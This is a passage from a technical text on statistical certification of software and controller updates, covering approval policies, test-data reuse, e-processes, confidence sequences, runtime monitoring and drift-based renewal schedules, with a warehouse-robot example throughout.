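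They then simulated a manufacturer whose updates exploit this definition. Each new version is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates. Each update is acceptable on its own, but two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. The table shows the average results after 200 rounds of proposals for five approval policies.

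| Policy | What a new version has to be compared with | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, since no updates are allowed | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Baseline | The original version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Limit on bad approvals | Every approved version | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
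| Limit on the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | Every approved version | 1.9 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

The Reset policy lost about 7 points on each measure. Comparing with the original version prevents that loss here, but it fails when the software improves and then gets worse. In a simulation where proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, the Baseline policy approved 43 versions and ended at 0.749 on both measures. The policy that limits bad approvals ended at 0.799. Reset ended at 0.801, so it isn't always harmful, but it leaves patients unprotected against a manufacturer whose updates repeatedly make small trade-offs.

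To limit bad approvals, Feng and colleagues test each new version against all approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stop at the first comparison it fails. Each comparison can use the version's full level, as in the fixed-sequence test. The levels of all versions tested within a moving window of 15 rounds must add up to at most 0.2, and a version's level becomes available again once its test leaves the window. As with a fresh yearly budget, the limit applies to each window, not to the whole deployment.

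Stricter approval also delays good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over 20 rounds was 0.753 with the limit on bad approvals, 0.771 with Reset and 0.790 when the simulated regulator approved everything. That loss in sensitivity seems modest. The guarantees also assume a stable patient population, which is a more serious limitation. When the ranking of the versions changed over time, the policy approved software that looked better only temporarily, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the version that never changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

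The robot's certificate is safer in this respect because it compares every version with the same limit of 1%. If the operator required only that each version be at most 0.2 percentage points riskier than the last, the robot's risk could rise from 0.5% to 1.5% in five updates, even if every test result were correct. Under the fixed limit, updates can still use up most of the robot's margin by raising its risk from 0.1% to 0.9%. A test that allows no failures would reveal this quickly, since a robot with a risk of 0.9% completes 1,081 runs without a failure only about 6 times in 100,000. A test that permits many failures would give less warning.

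### Testing many versions on the same data

Collecting fresh data for every attempt is expensive, especially if people have to label the data or if runs take place on a real floor. Engineers may therefore want to reuse a good test set for every new version. If they learn from the results, later versions can come to fit the peculiarities of that set.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who does this deliberately. The first model was already the best possible, so any approved change was a mistake. The developer proposed 50 changes, one after another, and learned only whether each had passed on a test set of 100 cases. With an uncorrected error level of 10% per test, at least one harmful change was approved in 75% of the simulations. The developer would have reported an improvement of at least 0.02 in the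 AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

#### Counting the possible histories

Reuse can be safe if the developer learns nothing except "pass" or "fail". Suppose the developer's next version depends only on the results so far and on information unrelated to the test set. Then the first version is fixed, there are two possible second versions, one for each result of the first test, and there are four possible third versions. For H tests, that makes 2^H − 1 possible versions in all. The developer will build only H of them, but all of them are fixed before the first test, so an ordinary union bound over them holds whichever ones the developer builds.

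Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, which describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. They distinguish between developers who see the results and developers who don't, and add an intermediate case in which developers see every result but the test set is replaced after the first pass. Every result before that pass is a failure, so there is only one possible history, and H versions need only H shares. The table shows the number of labelled examples needed to estimate a model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with a total error budget of 0.0001.

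| Procedure | Share per version | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version | δ | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, results kept from the developers | δ/32 | 63,381 |
| Up to 32 versions, new test set after the first pass | δ/32 | 63,381 per set |
| 32 versions, every result released | δ/2³² | 156,956 |
| 32 versions, new test set for each | δ/32 | About 2 million |

Dividing the budget by more than four billion is practical because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the divisor. Releasing every result requires about two and a half times as many labels as keeping the results secret, but only a thirteenth as many as 32 separate test sets would.

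Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels further when successive versions are similar. If the new and old models disagree on at most 10% of examples, the difference between their accuracies varies little from one example to the next. Comparing 32 versions then takes about 29,000 labels instead of 267,000 if the results are kept secret, and 67,000 instead of 642,000 if they are released. Examples on which the models agree can't affect the comparison and don't need labels, so each new version needs only about 2,200 new ones. They estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day.

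#### Moving shares to the versions that matter

Dividing the budget equally among all possible histories wastes most of it on versions that nobody will build. Feng and colleagues let the developer give more weight to likely histories, and when a version is approved, they pass its share on to later tests. Passing on the share is safe for the same reason as in the fallback procedure. If the approval was correct, the share was not used, and if it was wrong, the error the budget covers has already happened.

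Some methods for testing successive versions of a model on the same data account for the overlap between versions. Two models trained on nearly the same data tend to succeed or fail together on the same test cases, so a union bound counts much of their error twice. In one method, the developer writes down a plan for future updates before the first test, and versions that stay close to the plan get a more lenient threshold.

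In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 proposed updates, most of them real improvements, the standard correction approved two updates on average. Passing shares on raised this to 4.5, and the two methods that also use the overlap approved 5 and 5.5. Most of the gain came from passing shares on, which is also the easiest part to apply. The final models had an average AUC of 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the standard correction. The ranking of the methods was the same for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, though the differences were smaller.

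#### Reuse for the robot

The robot's engineers could store a set of simulated situations and replay it for each new version. To cover 520 certificates with every result released, they would need 36,322 stored situations instead of 562,120 new ones. But a stored set can't replace new samples when conditions in the warehouse change.

Reuse makes more sense within a single week. Suppose the engineers expect to need up to five versions before one passes. With a new sample for each version, they need 1,241 situations per attempt and up to 6,205 in total. If they replay the same sample and discard it after the first pass, 1,241 are enough.

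The saving depends on the engineers learning only that a version failed. In practice, they will want to watch the failed run to find out what went wrong. A recording contains far more information than a pass or fail result, so the count of possible histories no longer covers every version they might build next. They can still use the old sample for development, as Renggli and colleagues do with retired test sets, but the next certificate needs a new sample.

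### A worked ledger

A ledger lets the operator, or an outside auditor, check that the engineers kept to these rules. Suppose the operator sets aside shares of 0.00001 for up to 1,000 attempts over ten years, which is enough for 520 weekly certificates and 480 retries or extra versions. Each attempt then takes 1,146 clean runs, only 65 more than with 520 equal shares. The engineers fill in every column except the result before the runs begin. The first weeks might look like this:

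| Entry | Date | Version | Data | Share spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 January | 1.0 | Sample A, new | 0.00001 | Passed, certificate issued |
| 2 | 11 January | 1.0 | Sample B, new | 0.00001 | One violation, no certificate |
| 3 | 12 January | 1.1 | Sample B, replayed | 0.00001 | Passed, certificate cancelled the same day |
| 4 | 13 January | 1.1 | Sample C, new | 0.00001 | Passed, certificate issued |
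| 5 | 18 January | 1.1 | Sample D, new | 0.00001 | Passed, certificate not used |
| 6 | 18 January | 1.2 | Sample E, new | 0.00001 | Passed, certificate issued |

Entry 3 is the error. After the failure on 11 January, the engineers watched the recording, saw the robot clip a shelf while turning with a tall load, and changed how it turns. They then replayed sample B, which was a sensible way to check the repair. But they also issued a certificate based on the replay, even though they had built version 1.1 with knowledge of the sample.

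The share of 0.00001 doesn't cover that test. Even if the engineers used only the failed run from sample B, any of the 1,146 runs could have been the one that failed, and each could have led to a different repair. A union bound over these possible repairs, each tested on the other 1,145 runs, gives an error limit of 1,146 × 0.99^1,145, or about 0.0115, which is more than the whole ten-year budget. If the engineers had also studied the other runs, they could not give any useful limit.

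A colleague noticed the word "replayed" in the ledger that afternoon, before the robot went back to work. The operator cancelled the certificate, kept the entry and its charge in the ledger, and ordered a new sample. Version 1.1 passed on sample C the next day. Since nobody had relied on the cancelled certificate, it doesn't count as issued, and the conditional union bound covers the others. If the robot had worked under it, even for a day, the operator would have had to report it as outside the budget. A later pass on new data can't change what the operator knew when issuing the certificate.

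Entry 5 records a certificate that the operator never used, because the faster version 1.2 was ready a few hours later. The charge stays because otherwise the engineers could test a hundred versions, keep one that passed and be charged for only one attempt. They could have saved 1,146 situations by naming both versions in advance and testing them on sample D, but that would still have used two shares. By the evening of 18 January, the operator has spent 0.00006 and has 994 attempts left for the remaining 517 weekly certificates.

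## Evidence that can be checked at any time

Each attempt in the ledger takes 1,146 runs, and the engineers will want to check the results as they come in. If they treated every look as a separate test, they would have to divide the attempt's share among 1,146 looks under the union bound. If they instead use an e-process, the running measure of evidence that Dubey and Huo use for their alarm, one share covers any number of looks at the same claim.

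### Evidence as a bet

An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets, run after run, against the hypothesis that the robot's risk is at least ε. The odds are set so that, if the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected fortune after the next run is at most the present fortune, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale. The gambler can't go into debt, so the fortune M_n after n runs never falls below zero. If M_n grows very large, either the gambler has been extremely lucky or the hypothesis is false.

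An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value when the engineers stop is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. E-processes are slightly more general than nonnegative supermartingales that start at 1, all of which are e-processes.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can mislead. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(M_n ever reaches 1/β) ≤ β.

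To prove it, let the engineers stop when M first reaches 1/β, or after N runs if that comes sooner. The expected value of M when they stop is at most 1. In the histories where M reached 1/β its value is at least 1/β, and in all the others it is at least 0. So

1 ≥ E[M when they stop] ≥ (1/β) · P(M reaches 1/β within N runs),

and multiplying by β gives the result for N runs. Since N can be as large as we like, it also holds for an endless test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which limits a nonnegative quantity at one fixed time, to all times together.

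### Watching the zero-failure test

In the zero-failure test, the gambler bets everything on each run. The evidence starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε) after each pass, and drops to 0 after a violation. If the true risk is V, the expected factor on each run is (1 − V)/(1 − ε), which is at most 1 whenever V is at least ε, so Ville's inequality applies.

With ε = 0.01, the evidence is 99.8 after 458 passes and 100.8 after 459. It therefore reaches the threshold of 1/β = 100 after 459 passes, the same number the zero-failure test requires, so checking after every run requires no extra passes. With an equal share of the ten-year budget, the threshold is 52,000, and the evidence reaches it after the same 1,081 passes as before.

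Checking the results after each run can't make the certificate available sooner, but it lets the engineers stop at the first violation. A robot with a 5% risk of violation per run then fails after about 20 runs on average.

Koning and van Meer (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Anytime Validity is Free*. Their construction starts from any valid test with a planned number of observations. After each observation, it computes the chance that the test will end in a rejection if the hypothesis is true, using the lowest such chance if the hypothesis allows several distributions. This running chance is valid at any stopping time and agrees with the original test at the end. For a robot with a risk of exactly 1% and 300 clean runs behind it, the chance of completing the remaining 159 without a failure is 0.20. Dividing this by the chance at the outset, 0.0099, gives the evidence of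 20.4 after 300 runs.

Popular sequential tests have less power than fixed-size tests. In an example with 100 observations, Koning and van Meer find that the standard fixed-size test detects an effect 91% of the time, while a common sequential test does so 79% of the time, or 47% if it must estimate the effect size from the data. Their construction also detects the effect 91% of the time, but only at the planned 100 observations.

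### Bets that allow for violations

A gambler who holds some money back can recover from a violation. The gambler chooses a number q between 0 and ε, then multiplies the evidence by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) after each pass and by q/ε after each violation. The expected factor is again at most 1 if the risk is at least ε. The evidence grows fastest on average when q equals the robot's true risk, and q = 0 gives the zero-failure test. The table shows three choices of q, with ε = 0.01 and a share of 0.01/520.

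| q | Factor after a pass | Factor after a violation | Runs needed if all are clean | Robot with a risk of 0.1% | Robot with a risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0101 | 0 | 1,081 | Passes 34% of the time | Passes 0.4% of the time |
| 0.001 | 1.0091 | 0.1 | 1,200 | Passes after about 1,610 runs on average | Passes 9% of the time, however long the test |
| 0.005 | 1.0051 | 0.5 | 2,156 | Passes after about 2,500 runs on average | Passes after about 7,020 runs on average |

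With q = 0.001, a robot that has one violation needs about 254 extra passes, which brings its total to 1,456 runs, compared with 1,348 for a fixed-size test that permits one failure. With two violations it needs 1,711 runs instead of 1,575. This method takes about 8% more runs, but the engineers no longer have to decide beforehand how many failures to permit, and a good robot that has an unlucky start can keep running.

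Engineers who don't know the robot's risk can divide the initial unit among several values of q and add up the results. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) put half on q = 0 and divide the rest equally among nine values between 0 and ε. With this split, the robot needs at most 1,150 clean runs to reach the threshold, because the half on q = 0 is enough to reach it by then.

### Intervals that hold at all times

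A test of this kind concerns one value of ε, which the engineers choose in advance. A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible values instead and updates it after every observation. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of intervals CI_1, CI_2, … with

P(θ_t lies in CI_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ_t is the quantity of interest at time t. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of being right at one planned time. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of never being wrong.

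We can build a confidence sequence for a fixed risk by running a separate e-process against each possible value and keeping the values whose e-process has not reached 1/α. The sequence excludes the true value only if that value's e-process reaches 1/α, which has probability at most α by Ville's inequality, so no union bound over the other values is needed.

Usama and Qadir use both tools to certify updates of language models. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a hash of the declaration, so that nobody can alter it later. The certificate gives an upper bound on "leakage", the share of decisions that change on all other inputs. Checking it requires only the decisions of the old and new models, not the correct answers.

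For a leakage limit of 2% and an error level of 5%, an update that changes nothing outside its declared scope needs 451 samples with Usama and Qadir's confidence sequence. They prove that no valid procedure can need much fewer than 149, which is also the number the zero-failure test would need. They attribute the gap to the confidence sequence having to adapt to an unknown leakage rate, not to the continuous checking. Their bet with ten values of q, which tests only the 2% limit, needs 172. The robot's operator would likewise need more clean runs with a confidence sequence of this type, 1,828 instead of 1,081.

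They also simulated an ordinary fixed-sample bound, recomputing it after every five samples and stopping as soon as it looked good enough. This procedure falsely certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, compared with 3.3% for the bet and 0.05% for the confidence sequence.

Real updates can be certified, but not with standard training. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, legal questions or a news-sorting rule changed between 8% and 33% of the decisions outside the declared scope. When training also penalised departures from the old model's decisions, many updates could be certified at 5% leakage with a few hundred to a few thousand samples. No update was certified for open-ended chat, where processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of answers even when the model was unchanged.

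### What validity at all times costs

A confidence interval for an average must be wider to hold at all times than to hold at one time fixed in advance. The table gives the half-width, in standard errors, of a 95% interval for the mean of normally distributed observations. The second and third rows use formulas from Howard and colleagues.

| Method | 100 observations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
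| One planned look | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stitched boundary | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Mixture of bets, tuned for later looks | 8.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Union bound over every observation, with shares α/(t(t + 1)) | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.5 |

The union bound is wasteful here because successive looks, as in a clinical trial, share most of their data. In an example from *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), a union bound over looks needed 880 samples to show that a mean was positive, while a method based on a supermartingale needed 246.

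Stitching applies the union bound to periods of time rather than to every observation. Each period can, for instance, be twice as long as the last, so that a million observations fit into about 20 periods. A single bet covers all the looks within a period, and only the periods need separate shares of the confidence budget. The half-width in standard errors grows like √(log log t), compared with √(log t) for the union bound over every observation. With mixtures, the half-width also grows like √(log t), but half as fast as with the union bound.

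No method can estimate a mean at all times without an iterated logarithm in its margin of error. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average keeps straying about √(2 log log t) standard errors from the true mean, however long the test lasts. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, prove a matching lower bound for several common estimation problems by reducing them to a series of ever harder tests.

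In practice, the stitched boundary's slower growth rate matters little. With the formulas in the table, the mixture is narrower than the stitched boundary from about 600 observations to more than a billion. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that any boundary that is tighter later must be looser earlier, because all the looks share one error level. A boundary from Howard and colleagues stays within twice the fixed-sample width while the number of observations grows 100,000-fold. Even a twofold difference in width matters, because halving an interval's width takes about four times as many observations.

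When a hypothesis specifies a single distribution, one e-process can do nearly as well at every moment as the best test designed for that moment alone. Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, proves that this is impossible for normal data with an unknown mean and a variance s² below the hypothesised value of 1. The largest average loss in the logarithm of the evidence at any moment up to T then grows like (1 − s²) log log T. The robot's test avoids this loss because a risk of exactly ε is always the hardest case to rule out, so the hypothesis behaves like a single distribution.

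*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) describes a different method for tests without a planned end, in which a test stops only when a fixed fraction of all its looks, such as a tenth, have given significant results. A false conclusion then requires many falsely significant looks, so each look can have a more lenient threshold. If a test requires r significant looks, the threshold for each can be r times its share of the error budget. This holds for any dependence between looks.

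Bax and colleagues prove that the threshold cannot stay constant forever under their rule, but that the operator can come as close to this as desired. The required number of significant looks grows in proportion to t, so a constant threshold would need shares proportional to 1/t, and those add up to infinity. With shares proportional to 1/t^1.1, ten times as many looks tighten the threshold by only about 21%, whereas without the repetition rule it would become nearly 13 times stricter. The drawback is that the rule can take a long time to satisfy. If it requires a fifth of all looks to be significant and the first 1,000 show nothing, the next 250 all have to be significant.

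An e-process compares the evidence with a constant threshold of 1/β. This is consistent with the theorem because the number of standard errors needed to reach that threshold still grows.

### Looks and restarts

One share of the confidence budget covers every look at an e-process because all the looks follow a single fortune that started at 1. If the engineers reset the evidence to 1, the gambler gets new money and another chance, with probability β, of reaching the threshold by luck. For example, a robot's risk might be just above 1%, and the engineers might restart the 459-run test after every violation without changing the robot. At 1,000 runs a week, the robot would have about a 60% chance of getting a wrong certificate within ten weeks.

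| What the engineers do | New share needed? |
|---|---|
| Check the evidence after every run | No |
| Continue an undecided test of the same robot under the same conditions | No |
| Reset the evidence to 1 after a violation | Yes |
| Test a new version of the controller | Yes |
| Recertify because the warehouse may have changed | Yes |

Evidence about the old controller doesn't count towards the new one, even if the change seems harmless. But the engineers may change the test as long as the claim stays the same. Koning and van Meer show that the running chance of rejection can serve as the error level for the next test. After 300 clean runs, the robot's engineers could switch to any other test of the same claim at a level of 0.20, provided it uses new runs.

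For a long deployment, the operator needs an e-process within each certificate and a spending schedule across certificates. Usama and Qadir combine the two, giving successive updates inverse-square shares of the confidence budget. The tenth update would then need 728 samples instead of 451 if it had no leakage.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same structure to check that a new model is not noticeably worse than the one it replaces. If both models give the same answer, neither can be better on that input, so the check needs labelled examples only where they disagree. If they disagree rarely enough, it needs none. Among 1,672 checks of harmless updates, 56% finished without any labelled examples. The confidence sequence had an error level of 5%, but it missed the true difference in only one of 4,290 test streams without drift.

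Balachandran argues that checks at different updates may reuse the same data because the union bound doesn't require independence. Usama and Qadir require new data, or a much smaller share of the confidence budget that covers every possible history of decisions, whenever an earlier result on the same data influenced which model came next. Their advice is safer because the union bound still requires each check to keep to its own error limit, and using the test data to choose a model can make a check exceed that limit.

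### What a running test shows under drift

The bets rule out the hypothesis that the risk was at least ε on every run. So if the warehouse changes during a test and the evidence reaches 1/β, the engineers can conclude only that the risk was below ε on at least one run.

Suppose the robot has no risk for 450 runs, and then a new shelf raises its risk to 3%. It has a 76% chance of passing the last nine runs and getting a certificate for 1%. The certificate would be false when issued, and a smaller β would hardly help, because the few hundred extra passes it requires could also come before the change. The 459 passes do support a claim about the average. If the average risk over those runs was 1% or more, the chance of passing them all was at most 0.99^459, as long as the risk didn't change in response to the results. In this example the average was 0.06%, far below the 3% risk that people in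 the warehouse now face.

Confidence sequences have the same limitation. In Howard and colleagues' general setting, the interval covers the average of the expected values up to time t. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) distinguishes a "weak" hypothesis, that one forecaster has never been better than another on average so far, from a "strong" one, that it hasn't been better at any single time. Rejecting the weak hypothesis establishes more, but it can take longer. In an example from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), the difference between two policies rises above zero several times, but its running average first does so at step 2,037, and a test of the weak hypothesis can reject only after that.

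An average also rises slowly after the risk increases. If the robot has made 50,000 runs at a risk of 0.1% and its risk then jumps to 3%, the average takes more than 22,000 further runs to reach 1%.

One response is to give old data less weight, but this weakens the guarantee. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) proves that no fixed margin of error stays valid at all times for estimates that discount the past. Such an estimate always rests on roughly the same amount of recent data, so new data keeps creating chances for the error to exceed the margin, much as if the estimate were restarted again and again.

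Balachandran tested a confidence sequence that restarted every 2,000 points, with a 5% error level for each window. The simulated streams changed either smoothly or in sudden bursts. Under smooth drift, the intervals missed the window's average in 0.01% of windows. Without restarts, they missed the running average at some point in 6.3% of streams. Under bursts, the intervals missed in 6.5% of windows with restarts and in 15.6% of streams without them.

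These percentages measure different things. Each of the 429 streams had 20 windows, so about 560 windows failed under bursts, an average of 1.3 per stream. Restarting clearly helped under smooth drift, but the burst figures don't show that a whole stream was more likely to be free of errors. Even with perfect calibration, 20 windows at 5% each give a union bound of 100%. An operator who wants a 5% limit for the whole stream has to limit each window to 0.25%.

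### Watching a controller at work

E-processes can also raise an alarm while a controller is operating, as in Dubey and Huo's protocol. In that case β limits false alarms instead of false certificates, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to barrier functions for machines with random disturbances. These functions are never negative, are at least 1 outside the safe region and don't rise on average as the machine moves. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the function's starting value. But a function learned from data may not have these properties, or may lose them when conditions change. The monitor bets that the function will rise, with stakes based on the function's recent movements, and sounds an alarm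 when the evidence reaches the threshold. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develops a similar monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Cao and colleagues tested 1,000 starting states with a valid barrier function. The highest false-alarm rate for any of them was 0.9%, below the permitted 5%. They then tested a robot arm controlled by a learned model, adding faults such as commands in the wrong direction or a constant push on its hand. The arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46.11%). When alarms triggered a protective stop, the arm left its workspace in 19 of 180 (10.56%). There were no alarms in runs without a fault.

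That result depended on a threshold that was lower at the start of each run. The nominal limit on false alarms was 10%, but this threshold only guarantees a limit of about 27%. With the standard threshold, which does guarantee 10%, the arm left its workspace in 22.22% of the faulty runs. Some faults pushed it out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the stop. The arm completed its task in 5.56% of faulty runs with the stop and 6.67% without it. The completion rate rose to 56.11% only after Cao and colleagues had corrected the controller using the recorded runs.

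The monitor resets its evidence at the start of every run, so the false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. Cao and colleagues point out that a limit covering many runs together requires dividing the error level among them, which makes the monitor less sensitive. If the warehouse robot makes 520,000 runs in ten years and the operator accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm over that period, dividing the 10% equally among the runs raises the alarm threshold from 10 to 5.2 million. Evidence that grows by a constant factor at each step would take 6.7 times as long to reach the higher threshold, so a fault now caught after 30 steps would be caught after about 200.

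## Setting the interval from a known bound on drift

The schedules so far are based on weekly renewal, but an operator who knows how fast conditions can change may be able to renew much less often.

### The expiry rule

The tolerated risk ε_max is the highest violation probability the operator accepts at any time in operation. The drift rate ρ is an upper limit on how much the risk of an unchanged controller can rise per week. If a certificate is true, the risk on the day of issue is at most ε, and w weeks later it is at most ε + ρw. That sum stays within ε_max as long as

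w ≤ (ε_max − ε)/ρ.

After that, the certificate has expired. The risk may not have risen, but nobody can rule out that it is now too high.

Suppose the robot's operator tolerates a risk of 2%, certifies at 1%, and knows that the risk can rise by at most 0.25 percentage points a week. Each certificate then lasts 0.01/0.0025 = 4 weeks. If the operator renews every 13 weeks instead, the last nine weeks of each period have no valid certificate, and the risk could reach 4.25% before the next test. A stricter certificate wouldn't justify a 13-week interval, because even a robot with no risk on the day of issue could exceed 2% after eight weeks.

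If an operator always renews in time, the chance that the risk ever exceeds ε_max during the deployment is at most δ, because the risk can exceed ε_max only if some certificate was wrong.

Without drift, a certificate for an unchanged controller never expires. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that, for language models that act only when the risk is low enough, certifications are permanent and the test never needs a restart if conditions are exactly stable. If drift is bounded, the limit up to which the model can safely act may fall at each step by at most an amount proportional to the drift plus the spacing between the settings tested. The robot's operator could apply the same idea by lowering the robot's top speed as a certificate ages, provided the engineers know how much each reduction in speed lowers the risk.

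### The cheapest interval

Over H weeks, the operator needs

K = Hρ/(ε_max − ε)

certificates. Each takes about L/ε clean runs, where L = ln(K/δ) is the logarithmic confidence term for equal shares. The total number of runs is therefore about

HρL / (ε(ε_max − ε)).

A lower ε makes each certificate last longer but requires a longer test. If we treat L as constant, the total number of runs is smallest at ε = ε_max/2, where ε(ε_max − ε) is largest. Half the tolerated risk then goes to the certificate and half to drift, whatever the drift rate. The minimum is 4HρL/ε_max² runs, so doubling the drift rate requires about twice as many runs, and halving the tolerated risk requires about four times as many.

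This is a simplified calculation for the robot example, not a published result, and it makes several assumptions:

- The drift rate is known in advance and holds in every week.
- The engineers make all the runs for a certificate at the moment of issue.
- Every test uses fresh, independent runs and an equal share of δ.
- The robot passes every test at the first attempt, with no violations.
- Cost depends only on the number of runs, with no fixed cost per certificate.

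L grows slightly with the number of certificates. Allowing for this moves the best ε from 0.01 to about 0.0095 and the best interval from 4 weeks to about 4.2, which makes no practical difference.

The table gives the exact numbers for the robot over 520 weeks, with δ = 0.01, ε_max = 0.02 and ρ = 0.0025. In each row, ε is the highest level that still covers the whole interval.

| Weeks between certificates | ε | Certificates | Runs per certificate | Total runs |
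|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0175 | 520 | 616 | 320,320 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 260 | 673 | 174,980 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 174 | 777 | 135,198 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 130 | 943 | 122,590 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 104 | 1,229 | 127,816 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 87 | 1,810 | 157,470 |
| 7 | 0.0025 | 75 | 3,565 | 267,375 |

Any interval from three to five weeks is within about 10% of the minimum, so the operator can choose one that suits the warehouse's shifts. An interval that is too long is more dangerous than one that is too short, because the required ε falls to zero at eight weeks.

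Renewing the 1% certificate every four weeks takes 122,590 runs, compared with 562,120 for weekly renewal. Almost all of the reduction comes from issuing fewer certificates. If each of the 130 certificates still took 1,081 runs, the total would be 140,530. Each certificate also gets a larger share of the confidence budget, which shortens its test to 943 runs and removes another 17,940 runs in total.

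However, that comparison overstates the savings from the four-week interval. Certifying at 1% every week keeps the risk below 1.25%, which is stricter than the required 2%. To meet the 2% limit, a weekly test needs only ε = 0.0175, for a total of 320,320 runs, so moving to four weeks saves 62% of the runs rather than 78%.

With a tenth of the drift, the 1% certificate lasts 40 weeks, so the operator needs 13 certificates of 714 runs each, or 9,282 runs, in ten years. Good evidence that the warehouse changes slowly could save more runs than any way of dividing the confidence budget.

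#### When a renewal fails

The assumption that the robot always passes is the least realistic of the five. A robot with a true risk of 0.1% completes 943 runs without a violation only 39% of the time, and if it fails the test when the old certificate is about to expire, it has to stop. Permitting two violations lengthens the test to 1,417 runs but raises the chance of passing to 83%. The operator should also begin each test early enough to leave time for a retry.

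The drift rate is a worst case, too. If risk rose by 0.25 percentage points every week, a robot that started with no risk would reach 1% in four weeks and soon fail a test. Long deployments are possible only because the actual drift is usually smaller than the bound, or because engineers repair the controller and certify the new version.

### Runs that age during the test

The calculation also assumes that a test takes no time. In the real warehouse, at 1,000 runs a week, the oldest of the 943 runs is almost a week old when the engineers issue the certificate. The risk may have been lower then, so a clean run from that time is weaker evidence about the current risk.

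Let n be the number of runs per week and T the length of the test in weeks. If the risk at the end of the test is above ε, then s weeks earlier it was above ε − ρs. As long as T is at most ε/ρ, the violations to expect during the test add up to at least

n(εT − ρT²/2),

and the chance of seeing none is at most e to the power of minus this number. The number therefore has to reach ln(1/β). For the robot's 1% certificate, this takes about 1,100 runs instead of 943, spread over nearly eight days.

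Faster drift makes the problem worse until certification becomes impossible. At T = ε/ρ, the expression reaches its maximum of nε²/(2ρ). Older runs add nothing, because the risk could have been zero when the robot made them. The engineers can therefore issue a certificate only if

ρ ≤ nε² / (2 ln(1/β)).

For the robot, the limit on the drift rate is about 0.53 percentage points a week, roughly twice the assumed rate. If drift is faster than that, even a perfect robot's clean record would be too weak to support a 1% certificate. If several identical robots share the test, the limit rises in proportion to their number. Halving ε reduces the limit to a quarter of its value.

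Learning theory has a similar limit. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a learner that labels examples one after another while the correct labelling rule slowly changes. It describes earlier results showing that a learner can keep its error rate at ε if the rule changes by no more than a constant times ε²/d per example, where d measures how varied the possible rules are. For some common families of rules, such as separating two classes with a flat boundary, no learner can do this if the change per example exceeds a larger constant times ε²/d. The robot's limit has the same ε² because a smaller error requires more data and leaves less room for that data to go out of date.

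Hanneke and colleagues also give a bound that shows how much history to use. It is the sum of the average accumulated drift over the window and a sampling error. A longer window increases the drift term and reduces the sampling error, so an operator who pools too many months of runs for a longer clean record gets a weaker bound on today's risk.

Simulated runs avoid this problem because a computer can complete them all within hours. But they represent the warehouse as it was when the engineers last updated the simulator, so the certificate's life has to start from that date.

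#### Making old runs harder to pass

Engineers can also compensate for a run's age by requiring the robot to pass it by a wider margin. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* measures drift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that situations would have to move to turn the old distribution into the current one. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't, on its own, guarantee a small change in risk. If people stand 51 centimetres from the robot's path and the minimum allowed is 50, a shift of two centimetres can turn every safe run into a violation.

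The method therefore requires the robot to be safe in the recorded situation and in every situation within a radius r of it. If the average shift since the run is at most D, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a shift larger than r to D/r. Setting r = D/θ keeps this chance at or below θ for every run. Older runs have a larger D, so they get a larger radius. The certified risk is the risk in the stricter test plus θ.

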